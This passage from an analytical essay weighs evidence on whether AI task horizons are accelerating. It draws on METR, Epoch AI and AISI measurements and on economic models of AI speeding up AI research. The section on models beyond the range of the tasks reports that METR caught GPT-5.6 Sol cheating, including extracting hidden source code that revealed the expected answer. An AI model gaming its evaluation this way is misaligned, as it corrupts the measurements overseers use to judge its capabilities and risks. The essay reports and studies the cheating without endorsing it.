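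A handful of tasks can affect the measured horizon more than the choice of curve does. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models changed by only 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, success rose from 0% to 100% on one of these tasks and from 25% to 100% on another. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. The results seem genuine, but they show that the trend can depend heavily on the subject matter of a few long tasks.

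Barry was least sure about errors in the task lengths. About 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest. If a six-hour task is listed at 18 hours, a model that passes it gets credit for an 18-hour task.

To estimate the effect, Barry added extra random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extended that relationship backwards to the case of no errors. This lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but had little effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5. Such errors could therefore make a steady exponential trend seem to curve upward at the end. Barry considers the method inconclusive and could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. A cruder check,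 which capped all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

The next table shows how these adjustments would affect the doubling time if the earlier models' horizons stayed the same. Each figure compares only two models, so none can replace METR's fitted trend.

| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Basis | Days per doubling since GPT-4 | Days per doubling since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
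|---|---|---|---|
| 66 hours | top of the 95% interval | 104 | 57 |
| 12 hours | METR's estimate | 138 | 97 |
| 7.6 hours | adjusted for errors in task lengths | 151 | 118 |
| 7.2 hours | private tasks only | 153 | 122 |
| 5.3 hours | bottom of the 95% interval | 163 | 144 |

Even the lowest value gives a doubling time shorter than 196 days, so there is fairly strong evidence that horizons have grown faster recently than over the whole period. The size of the speed-up is far less certain. Estimates for the most recent year range from 57 to 144 days, which is consistent with a doubling time that is still shrinking or one that stopped shrinking in 2024. Lee (2026) likewise concludes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

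### The 80% horizon

The 80% horizon has probably sped up too, but by less. Both horizons doubled about every 213 days in METR's original data. On the original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists 20 minutes for o3 and Claude Opus 4, and 25 minutes for GPT-5. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, the 80% horizon therefore grew at a rate of one doubling about every 220 days, while the 50% horizon doubled about every 135 days.

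Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed this gap. Barry's results imply that its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes on the expanded tasks, up from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that rate, the 80% horizon doubled every 156 days, while the 50% horizon doubled every 97. The 80% horizon may have grown more slowly than this, because the mistake METR corrected in March had made earlier models' 80% horizons too short. The two models' 80% horizons were also measured on different sets of tasks.

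Much of the remaining gap may come from the fitted curves, which Zhao found flatten for the strongest models. Barry's alternative fits raised recent 80% horizons by up to 100%. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 2 hours 20 minutes, the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 107 days. When the fit uses one slope for all models, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both must double at the same rate. That version also made the best predictions, so there is little reason to think reliability on shorter tasks follows a separate trend. METR also describes the two trends as very similar.

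### Models beyond the range of the tasks

The answer to whether horizons are accelerating depends increasingly on models whose horizons METR's tasks cannot measure. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it passes. Once a model passes most of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the results put almost no upper limit on its estimated horizon.

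Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Days per doubling since Claude Opus 4.6 |
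|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | no growth |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 55 |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given | 31 or fewer |

The last column, calculated from the dates of Claude Opus 4.6's release and METR's report, ranges from no progress to a doubling every month. Neither extreme is a fair reading, because counting every attempt to cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving these attempts out removes all data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper end of the interval reaches almost six work-years.

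METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is reasonable for assessing the model's risks, but it is not evidence that the trend has stayed the same, because METR assumed some continuity to reach it.

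Gaps in coverage add to the uncertainty. METR's page of horizons, whose latest logged update is from 8 May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement. METR cites limited capacity and says it publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it is confident in. If the strongest models are the hardest to estimate with confidence, the published series will tend to leave out the models that would show an acceleration.

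METR has since turned to other kinds of tests. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen to show whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR's *Notes* from July to mid-November covered questions such as how to compare agents when their performance depends on how much money they spend, and whether AI has sped up discoveries in mathematics and computer security.

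METR released a larger update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes it as evidence on public models' abilities relevant to accelerating AI research. The update includes a new horizon chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The summary describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially. This does not establish whether the doubling time has kept shrinking, because "exponential" in a news report may mean a constant doubling time or simply very fast growth.

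Models did much worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on less tidy work can still be fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks at the company rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

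Harder and more open-ended tasks should make it possible to measure stronger models, but they also change what a horizon means. If new models are tested on more tasks that require judgement than earlier models were, their horizons could be shorter and growth could appear to slow. To find out whether the doubling time has changed, METR would have to run old and new models on the same tasks. Even then, the doubling time could differ from earlier estimates, as it did when METR expanded its task set in January.

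## One step up or continuing acceleration?

Task horizons have grown faster since about 2024 than before, but this may have been a one-time increase in the growth rate that came with reasoning models, not a continuing acceleration. Only a continuing acceleration supports forecasts in which doubling times keep shrinking.

### How one change can look like many

Suppose horizons doubled every seven months, the pace METR reported in its first paper, until the doubling time dropped to four months and stayed there. At various dates after the change, an analyst fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The table shows the doubling times the analyst would find if METR could measure the best horizon every day without error. One column uses only the most recent 24 months of data, and the other uses all data starting four years before the change.

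| Months since the change | Fitted doubling time, last 24 months | Fitted doubling time, all data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 6 | 6.3 months | 6.8 months |
| 12 | 5.1 months | 6.5 months |
| 18 | 4.3 months | 6.2 months |
| 24 | 4.0 months | 5.9 months |
| 36 | 4.0 months | 5.4 months |

An analyst who repeated the 24-month fit every six months would report four consecutive drops in doubling time, although the true doubling time changed only once. The estimate from a fit to all the data keeps falling for years because the data still include the slow early period. Moving only the start date forward has the same effect as moving the whole window, so a single change could explain why METR's doubling times get shorter with each later start date.

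A recent change is also easy to miss, because six months after it the 24-month fit shows growth only 12% faster than before. In March 2025, METR compared growth from 2023 to 2025 with growth since 2019 in an exploratory analysis that excluded its shortest tasks. The rates agreed to within 11%, which was weak evidence against a change in late 2024.

Distinguishing a single change in pace from continuing acceleration requires looking only at models released after the change. The doubling time of their horizons would stay at four months if the pace changed once, but would fall to three months and then two if growth were still accelerating. The horizons METR measured doubled slightly more slowly after Claude 3.7 Sonnet than just before it. This looks more like a single change, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to be sure.

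### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight curves predicted progress on four measures of capability. Two of the measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. Epoch AI built the other two with item response theory, one from several maths benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

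The next table lists the curves, where t is time in years and y is the score. For METR's measure, y is the logarithm of the horizon.

| Curve | Formula for y | Meaning for task horizons |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Constant doubling time |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new constant doubling time |
| Line with at most one corner | a + bt, where b can change once | At most one change in the doubling time |
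| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Doublings per year rise, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Doublings per year rise by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Doublings per year rise at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | Doublings per year rise by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Infinite horizon at date t₀ |

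Horizons grow superexponentially on the last five curves. Epoch AI's hyperbola is even steeper near its end date than the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, because the logarithm of the horizon approaches infinity much faster on the hyperbola.

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to early results, up to January 2024 for METR's horizons and June 2024 for its own index, and measured the errors on later ones. It then added one observation and repeated the process. The main test was the error over the following six months, a period Epoch AI had chosen in advance.

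Epoch AI also reached the same main conclusions with four versions of the data. One included only models that set a new record, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, with straight lines between records in one of them so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

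The success of the reasoning split supports a regime shift, but it doesn't rule out continuing acceleration. On each of the three measures, several upward-bending curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Comparing forecasts over only six months can also reject a curve that bends sharply, but has little power against a gentle one. Starting from the same horizon and a four-month doubling time, growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last is only 3% ahead of exponential growth after six months and about 31% ahead after a year.

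The jump makes recent growth rates harder to interpret. If the change in the first table had also doubled horizons overnight, the doubling time in the 24-month fit would have fallen to 3.6 months after a year and a half, then risen back to four. An analyst would have seen an acceleration followed by a slowdown, although the underlying pace had been constant throughout.

### What reasoning models changed

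A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, which lets it spend more computation on hard problems and correct some of its mistakes. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, models began to write out their reasoning, developers let them use more computation per answer, and reinforcement learning became a larger part of training. The first two changes could explain a jump, because they help as soon as a model has learned to use them. Reinforcement learning could explain the steeper slope, because developers started with little of it and could increase it quickly.

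Hilton, like *METR Time Horizons*, expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and total compute grows fourfold a year, it would use the whole budget after about five years of tenfold annual growth, or about 17 months of hundredfold annual growth. Another new technique could then speed up growth again, but Hilton argues that the size of the boost from reinforcement learning is no evidence of how often such techniques will appear.

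Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A computer can check the answer to a maths problem or run tests on a program in seconds, so developers can train on enormous numbers of attempts, whereas a business strategy might take a year to succeed or fail. The three measures that accelerated depend mostly on programming and maths, and Epoch AI warns that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The same caveat applies to METR's tasks, which are scored automatically.

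Hilton also thinks progress in coding has come mainly from tasks that are easy to check, with some of the gains carrying over to other tasks. He says progress has been much less impressive in work such as running a small business. Developers might eventually pay for slow, expensive feedback from real projects, but he thinks building the systems to collect it could take several years. If he is right, horizons for ordinary jobs might lag behind the ones METR measures and then have their own period of faster growth.

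WeirdML only partly fits this explanation, because a computer can also score its results. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's unusual restrictions may matter. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on working that way. The gains may therefore depend on what developers train for as well as whether the work is easy to check. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

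The timing doesn't fit perfectly either. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in its index had sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, while growth in METR's horizons had sped up by 40% in October. Models without reasoning also improved faster after April. In Epoch AI's table, the best of them gained 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then ten points in less than 11 months to GPT-4.5. These scores are uncertain by several points, but they suggest that something besides written reasoning contributed. Epoch AI also acknowledges that its method looks for a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more gradual.

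### How much weight a curved fit deserves

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's results and found little evidence for or against superexponential growth. Moss jointly estimated task difficulty, AI ability and the growth of that ability. The curves were at most about six points apart on a standard measure of how well they predict left-out results. The table shows when each curve reaches two 50% horizons, with 95% intervals.

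| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

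The straight line and the quadratic reach a one-month horizon ten months apart and a 125-year horizon 31 months apart. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power law could have bent upward or downward, and the data did not support a downward bend. Moss treated the human task times as exact, so these intervals understate the true uncertainty.

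In the replies, a METR researcher pointed out that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older results, the four curves still fitted about equally well, but the trend now had a sharp bend around Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve followed well. Moss did not test two straight lines joined at a bend, partly because the calculations took so long. The comparison therefore leaves out the kind of explanation that did best in Epoch AI's study.

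Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because hard tasks lower an agent's average success more than easy ones raise it. METR's Alexander Barry replied that his own Bayesian model produced recent 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Accepting Moss's correction would move the forecast dates for 80% horizons 10 to 20 months later but would not change the trend's curvature.

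Growth could also be slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fit METR's data with an S-shaped curve and separate base capabilities from reasoning capabilities. Their preprint is dated 5 February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day, and its 12-hour horizon was more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had therefore not levelled off by then, though growth could still slow later.

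Hilton argued in 2025, after GPT-5 came out, that a superexponential fit to METR's measurements deserves no more than about 5% weight. He was not denying that growth could become superexponential. He considered this fairly likely eventually, because of AI speeding up AI research, but thought that existing measurements said almost nothing about when. He gave several reasons for expecting an exponential until then:

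- The recent speed-up had an ordinary explanation in reinforcement learning, and AI was not yet helping research enough to have much effect on the trend.
- An AI gets feedback about half as often on tasks twice as long, so training it to do them should take about twice as much compute. If compute grows exponentially, horizons should too.
- Trends that depend on many factors often speed up or slow down for a while, so a faster year is usually not the start of a lasting acceleration.
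- A straight line already fitted fairly well, so the data did not justify a curve with extra parameters.

One of the *AI 2027* forecasters replied that he mostly agreed about the data. He and his colleagues had originally given superexponential and exponential growth equal weight because they thought longer tasks required few new skills, not because of the shape of METR's chart. Hilton had compared that idea to expecting a chess program to find it easier to go from a rating of 3400 to 3500 than from 2400 to 2500. The forecaster answered that 3400 is far above any human player, whereas he was describing an AI approaching the level of the best people. He said that going from million-year tasks to ten-million-year ones is more like going from 2799.99 to 2799.991.

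Someone who finds the argument from skills convincing can therefore accept the 5% figure and still assign a much higher probability to superexponential growth. Hilton's argument only rules out using the recent speed-up as a second, independent reason to expect it.

Hilton proposed forecasting one year ahead with an exponential fitted to the past year, and five years ahead with one fitted to the past five. Horizons doubled about every 83 days between GPT-4o and GPT-5. At that pace, they would have reached about 16 hours by February 2026, when METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That measurement can be explained without any further acceleration, though its interval of 5 to 66 hours is wide enough to allow for some.

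### General capability since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more models than METR's horizons and has no fixed longest task, so it is better for detecting acceleration among reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the index's record score has risen linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI earlier estimated a rise of about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8.

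There is no sign of further acceleration between the first and second parts of the period since September 2024. From o1-mini to GPT-5, the record rose by 13.4 points in 11 months, or 14.8 a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 12.5 points in 10 months, or 14.9 a year. But the first part includes a large jump to o1 in December 2024. From o1 to GPT-5, the pace was only 11.5 points a year, so there could have been a mild acceleration afterwards, though the uncertainty in Claude Fable 5's score alone is enough to explain the difference.

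Scores also change after publication. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, says that Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks. GPT-5.2's score rose from 152.0 to 153.3 between two versions of the table, a difference equal to about a month's progress.

If models gain 14 points a year and horizons double every four months, each doubling corresponds to 4.7 points, close to the five that Naam reports. If AI were already speeding up research substantially, the index should be rising faster each year, unless other sources of progress were slowing down. The index showed no clear sign of acceleration up to the summer of 2026. But a steady index is not evidence against inherent superexponentiality.

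Claude Mythos Preview briefly looked like a break from the trend because it represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index. But Todd cited an outside estimate that put it at about 161 points on the public index, roughly on trend. He thought the larger jump was most likely due to chance, including Anthropic catching up after a slow period, or to an unusually large training run. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times larger, and developers can't repeat such an increase every two months.

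Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two major models were also above the trend. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. No July model in the table scored higher. After a strong spring, the record rose by less than one point in about three months, compared with the 3.5 points the trend would have added. This fits a steady trend with uneven releases better than a new, much faster trend.

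### Cyberattack tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons on self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit security weaknesses. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the doubling time appeared to fall sharply. AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025, but in February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

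The drop in the estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 may partly reflect how AISI made the estimates. If both covered the period since September 2024, horizons would have had to double about every seven weeks between November and February to lower the average that much. It seems more likely that the estimates had different starting dates or that the first included few models. The February estimate does not depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

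The results for the two newest models are stronger evidence of acceleration, but AISI's tasks are too short to show how much faster progress has become. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. AISI therefore considers it unclear whether the two models' results are a one-time break or the start of a faster trend.

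AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text a model reads or writes) per task may also hide some of the growth. Newer models benefit more from larger limits, so a fixed limit holds them back more than it does older models. But without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

AISI estimated that METR's 80% horizon for leading models from o1-preview onward doubled every 4.2 months excluding Mythos Preview, or every 4.0 months including it. AISI describes the pace before Mythos as consistent, which fits a single step up in the growth rate in 2024.

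### Mathematics

Maths may provide the best evidence for continuing acceleration, though nobody has measured it carefully. Hilton, who had been sceptical of superexponential fits, reconsidered the question in 2026 after progress surprised him. He cites Noam Brown, an AI researcher, who describes models moving each year to problems that take people about ten times as long. They went from five-second school problems to one-minute competition problems, ten-minute ones, and then International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which take about 100 minutes. A tenfold increase each year is a steady doubling time of 3.6 months.

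On that trend, models would have been able to solve problems that take a thousand hours in the spring of 2028. Brown had guessed that around 2028 AI might solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, but said it happened much sooner. If models had gone from 100 minutes in July 2025 to a thousand hours by the end of 2026, the average doubling time of their horizon would have been less than two months.

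A single solved problem cannot establish a 50% horizon, especially since people hear more often about the problems AI solves than about those it fails to solve. One commenter objected that no human can routinely solve Millennium problems, so the human time for them is artificially long. Hilton answered that mathematicians often spend thousands of hours on one problem, and that even a minimum that large would be informative.

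Another commenter, however, saw no clear superexponential trend in Epoch AI's maths scores, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. Hilton replied that such a score could rise steadily while the equivalent human time accelerated. This would be inherent superexponentiality, and it would contradict an assumption in his own case for exponential growth, that the time humans need for a task rises in step with the amount of work an AI must do before it gets feedback.

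Hilton calls for a study that compares models at similar computing costs, counts failed attempts as well as successes, and bases task times on mathematicians competent at each kind of problem. If the study confirmed the apparent acceleration, he would treat that as substantial evidence against his earlier argument and change his view of how quickly AI will overtake people in other fields.

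## How AI research by AI could shorten doubling times: the models

Economists and philosophers have modelled research feedback, in which AI helps build better AI faster. Their results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what limits AI research.

### Once around the loop

Suppose the horizon of an AI company's agents grows from two hours to eight. Researchers can give the agents longer tasks, such as writing and debugging the code for an experiment, so the company tests more ideas each month. Some of those ideas make algorithms more efficient, so training a model of a given capability takes less computing power. With its usual training budget, the company then trains a more capable model with a longer horizon. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it already delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

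The loop can weaken at several points. One is that the work people still do limits the gain from automating the rest. If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly, the researcher would get at most twice as much done. Todd thinks Claude Opus 4.6 could automate less than half of that work, because METR's tasks are tidier than most research.

Experiments also need compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a company already has more ideas than it can test, more ideas from AI will add little.

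Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. An estimate of zero means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute, and an estimate above one means they can largely make up for a shortage. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted all research compute. They got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they considered only experiments at the scale of the largest models. Whether the evidence points to a compute bottleneck therefore depends on whether smaller experiments are good enough.

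Finally, ideas get harder to find. AI developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, for example. Most of the models use an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If R stays constant, growth in A slows as A rises. A one-time gain in researchers' productivity therefore speeds up progress only temporarily. Growth stays faster only if research effort also keeps growing faster.

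### From labour productivity to overall pace

Todd accepts an outside estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and concludes that this would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Figures in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) could explain why progress would speed up less than researcher productivity.

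- Research takes compute as well as labour. One estimate for OpenAI gives labour an exponent of about 0.67 and compute 0.33. With compute unchanged, research effort rises by a factor of 1.6^0.67, or 1.37.
- Better algorithms are only one source of longer horizons. The paper's estimates imply that they contributed 46% of horizon growth, and larger training runs the other 54%. If only the first part speeds up, the overall pace is 0.54 + 0.46 × 1.37 = 1.17 times the old one.

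A four-month doubling time would fall to about 3.4 months. If researchers were four times as productive, by the same calculation the pace would be 1.7 times as fast and the doubling time would be about 2.3 months. This agrees with Anthropic's estimate that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace. Duplicated work would make both speedups smaller.

### The condition for continuing acceleration

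Whether the loop keeps speeding up depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. Under Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimates, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 0.065 points. Each point increases research effort by about 9%, so effort rises by about 0.6%, which eventually raises efficiency by another 0.6%. The next round adds about 0.3%, and the total gain approaches 2.4%. If the first 1% had instead produced another 1.2%, each round would have added more than the last.

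The loop sustains its own acceleration when

G = (return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is λ/β in Jones's equation, so it already accounts for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The table shows what G would mean if growth in staff and compute for experiments were enough, without feedback, to double algorithmic efficiency every eight months. It assumes that G stays constant and that growth has had time to settle.

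| G | Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months |
| 0.25 | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months |
| 0.75 | 2 months |
| 1 or more | keeps shrinking |

A constant G below 1 produces a regime shift, and progress slows again if staff and compute stop growing. But doubling times would also shrink while G was rising. If G rose gradually from 0.25 to 0.75 over several years, horizons could curve upward throughout, even though the loop could never sustain itself. An upward curve would therefore not prove that G had passed 1.

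### Whether the feedback is strong enough today

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. For G to exceed 1, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reported gains, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents launched, and they conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration. They add that the figure has been increasing.

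That 9% is the least certain number in the calculation. Reported gains measure how much AI helps in total, whereas the formula requires the effect of making AI slightly more capable. Cunningham and colleagues also describe estimating this effect by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI models by the value of better models relative to more copies. They put that relative value at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. If running AI took 10% of a research budget, each point would raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. For each point to raise it by 15%, running AI would have to take at least half the budget.

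No public data show the actual share, though OpenAI has said that the part of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The second method also has weaknesses, since it assumes that companies divide their spending efficiently and relies on older studies of the tradeoff between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Still, the gap between the two methods' estimates is a reason to treat 9% as a guess.

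The threshold also depends on the return to research. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that were right and research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the estimated 9% would exceed it. However, tenfold growth fits the rest of the model badly. Combined with the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute, it would have raised the index by about 25 points a year, whereas Epoch AI measured 14. Threefold growth implies about 17.

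Even if G exceeded 1, it might not stay there. Suppose two parts of training each use half the compute, and AI research makes one of them ten times as efficient. Overall efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.8, and further progress on that part alone could not raise the total gain above a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as they are on METR's tasks, so horizons could speed up temporarily even if other abilities didn't.

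In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a METR note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration very loose. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration also leaves out a slower loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more compute.

### More tasks and more AI researchers

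Many copies of a weak model may not be able to replace a stronger one, just as a company can't replace its best researcher with any number of first-year students. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore splits the feedback into two parts. AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task, and it has to use less compute, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people delay the rest, and if it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread a fixed number of chips over more and more work.

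In this model, progress keeps accelerating without extra chips or people only if both of these ratios exceed 1:

efficiency return = g_ν / g_R

capability return = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

The growth rates in the table are continuous rates per year, so 0.69 means one doubling a year.

| Input | Meaning | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν | Growth in AI output per unit of compute on a fixed task | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
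| g_R | Growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| g_h | Growth in METR's 50% horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| s | Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| k | How quickly longer horizons use up the work left to people | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| σ | How easily progress on one research task makes up for lack of progress on another | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The baseline efficiency return is 1.07 and the capability return is 3.45. Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect how widely published estimates vary.

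The choice of METR trend matters little here. The baseline uses the 131-day doubling time since 2023, but the capability return would still be about 2.3 with the 196-day doubling time since 2019. The 46% software share comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's estimates, so it does not independently confirm them.

The value of k is more doubtful. At 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Tadepalli estimated k from the distribution of METR's task lengths, using only the 15 human-timed tasks longer than four hours. METR chose those tasks to test AI systems, and they may not resemble the mix of work at an AI company. Lowering the cutoff to one hour reduces k to 0.52, so that each doubling automates about 30% of the remaining work. The capability return would then be about 1.4, which is still above the threshold but much closer to it.

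The efficiency return determines the result, and it depends mostly on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs would. The baseline uses four estimates of this rate, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, or from a gain of 9% a year to more than a tripling.

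The baseline also counts only staff as an input to research. It would be reasonable to include compute for experiments, which would raise g_R to about 1.15 and lower the efficiency return to 0.8. The model would then predict that progress slows down once staff and compute stop growing, which is the reverse of the baseline result.

### If compute sets the pace

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. AI researchers then can't speed it up, however many a company runs, so the model rules out a self-sustaining acceleration from the start. Because horizons and compute have both grown exponentially, the model implies that

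growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is constant. If compute grew half as fast, horizons would take twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. Horizons rose roughly in a straight line with training compute on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. This supports the link from compute to horizons but does not test whether AI labour could replace compute in research.

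The strength of that link is also uncertain. In these families, doubling training compute lengthened the horizon by about 37%. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 index points per doubling of compute implies an increase of nearly 90%, if five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, as Naam reports.

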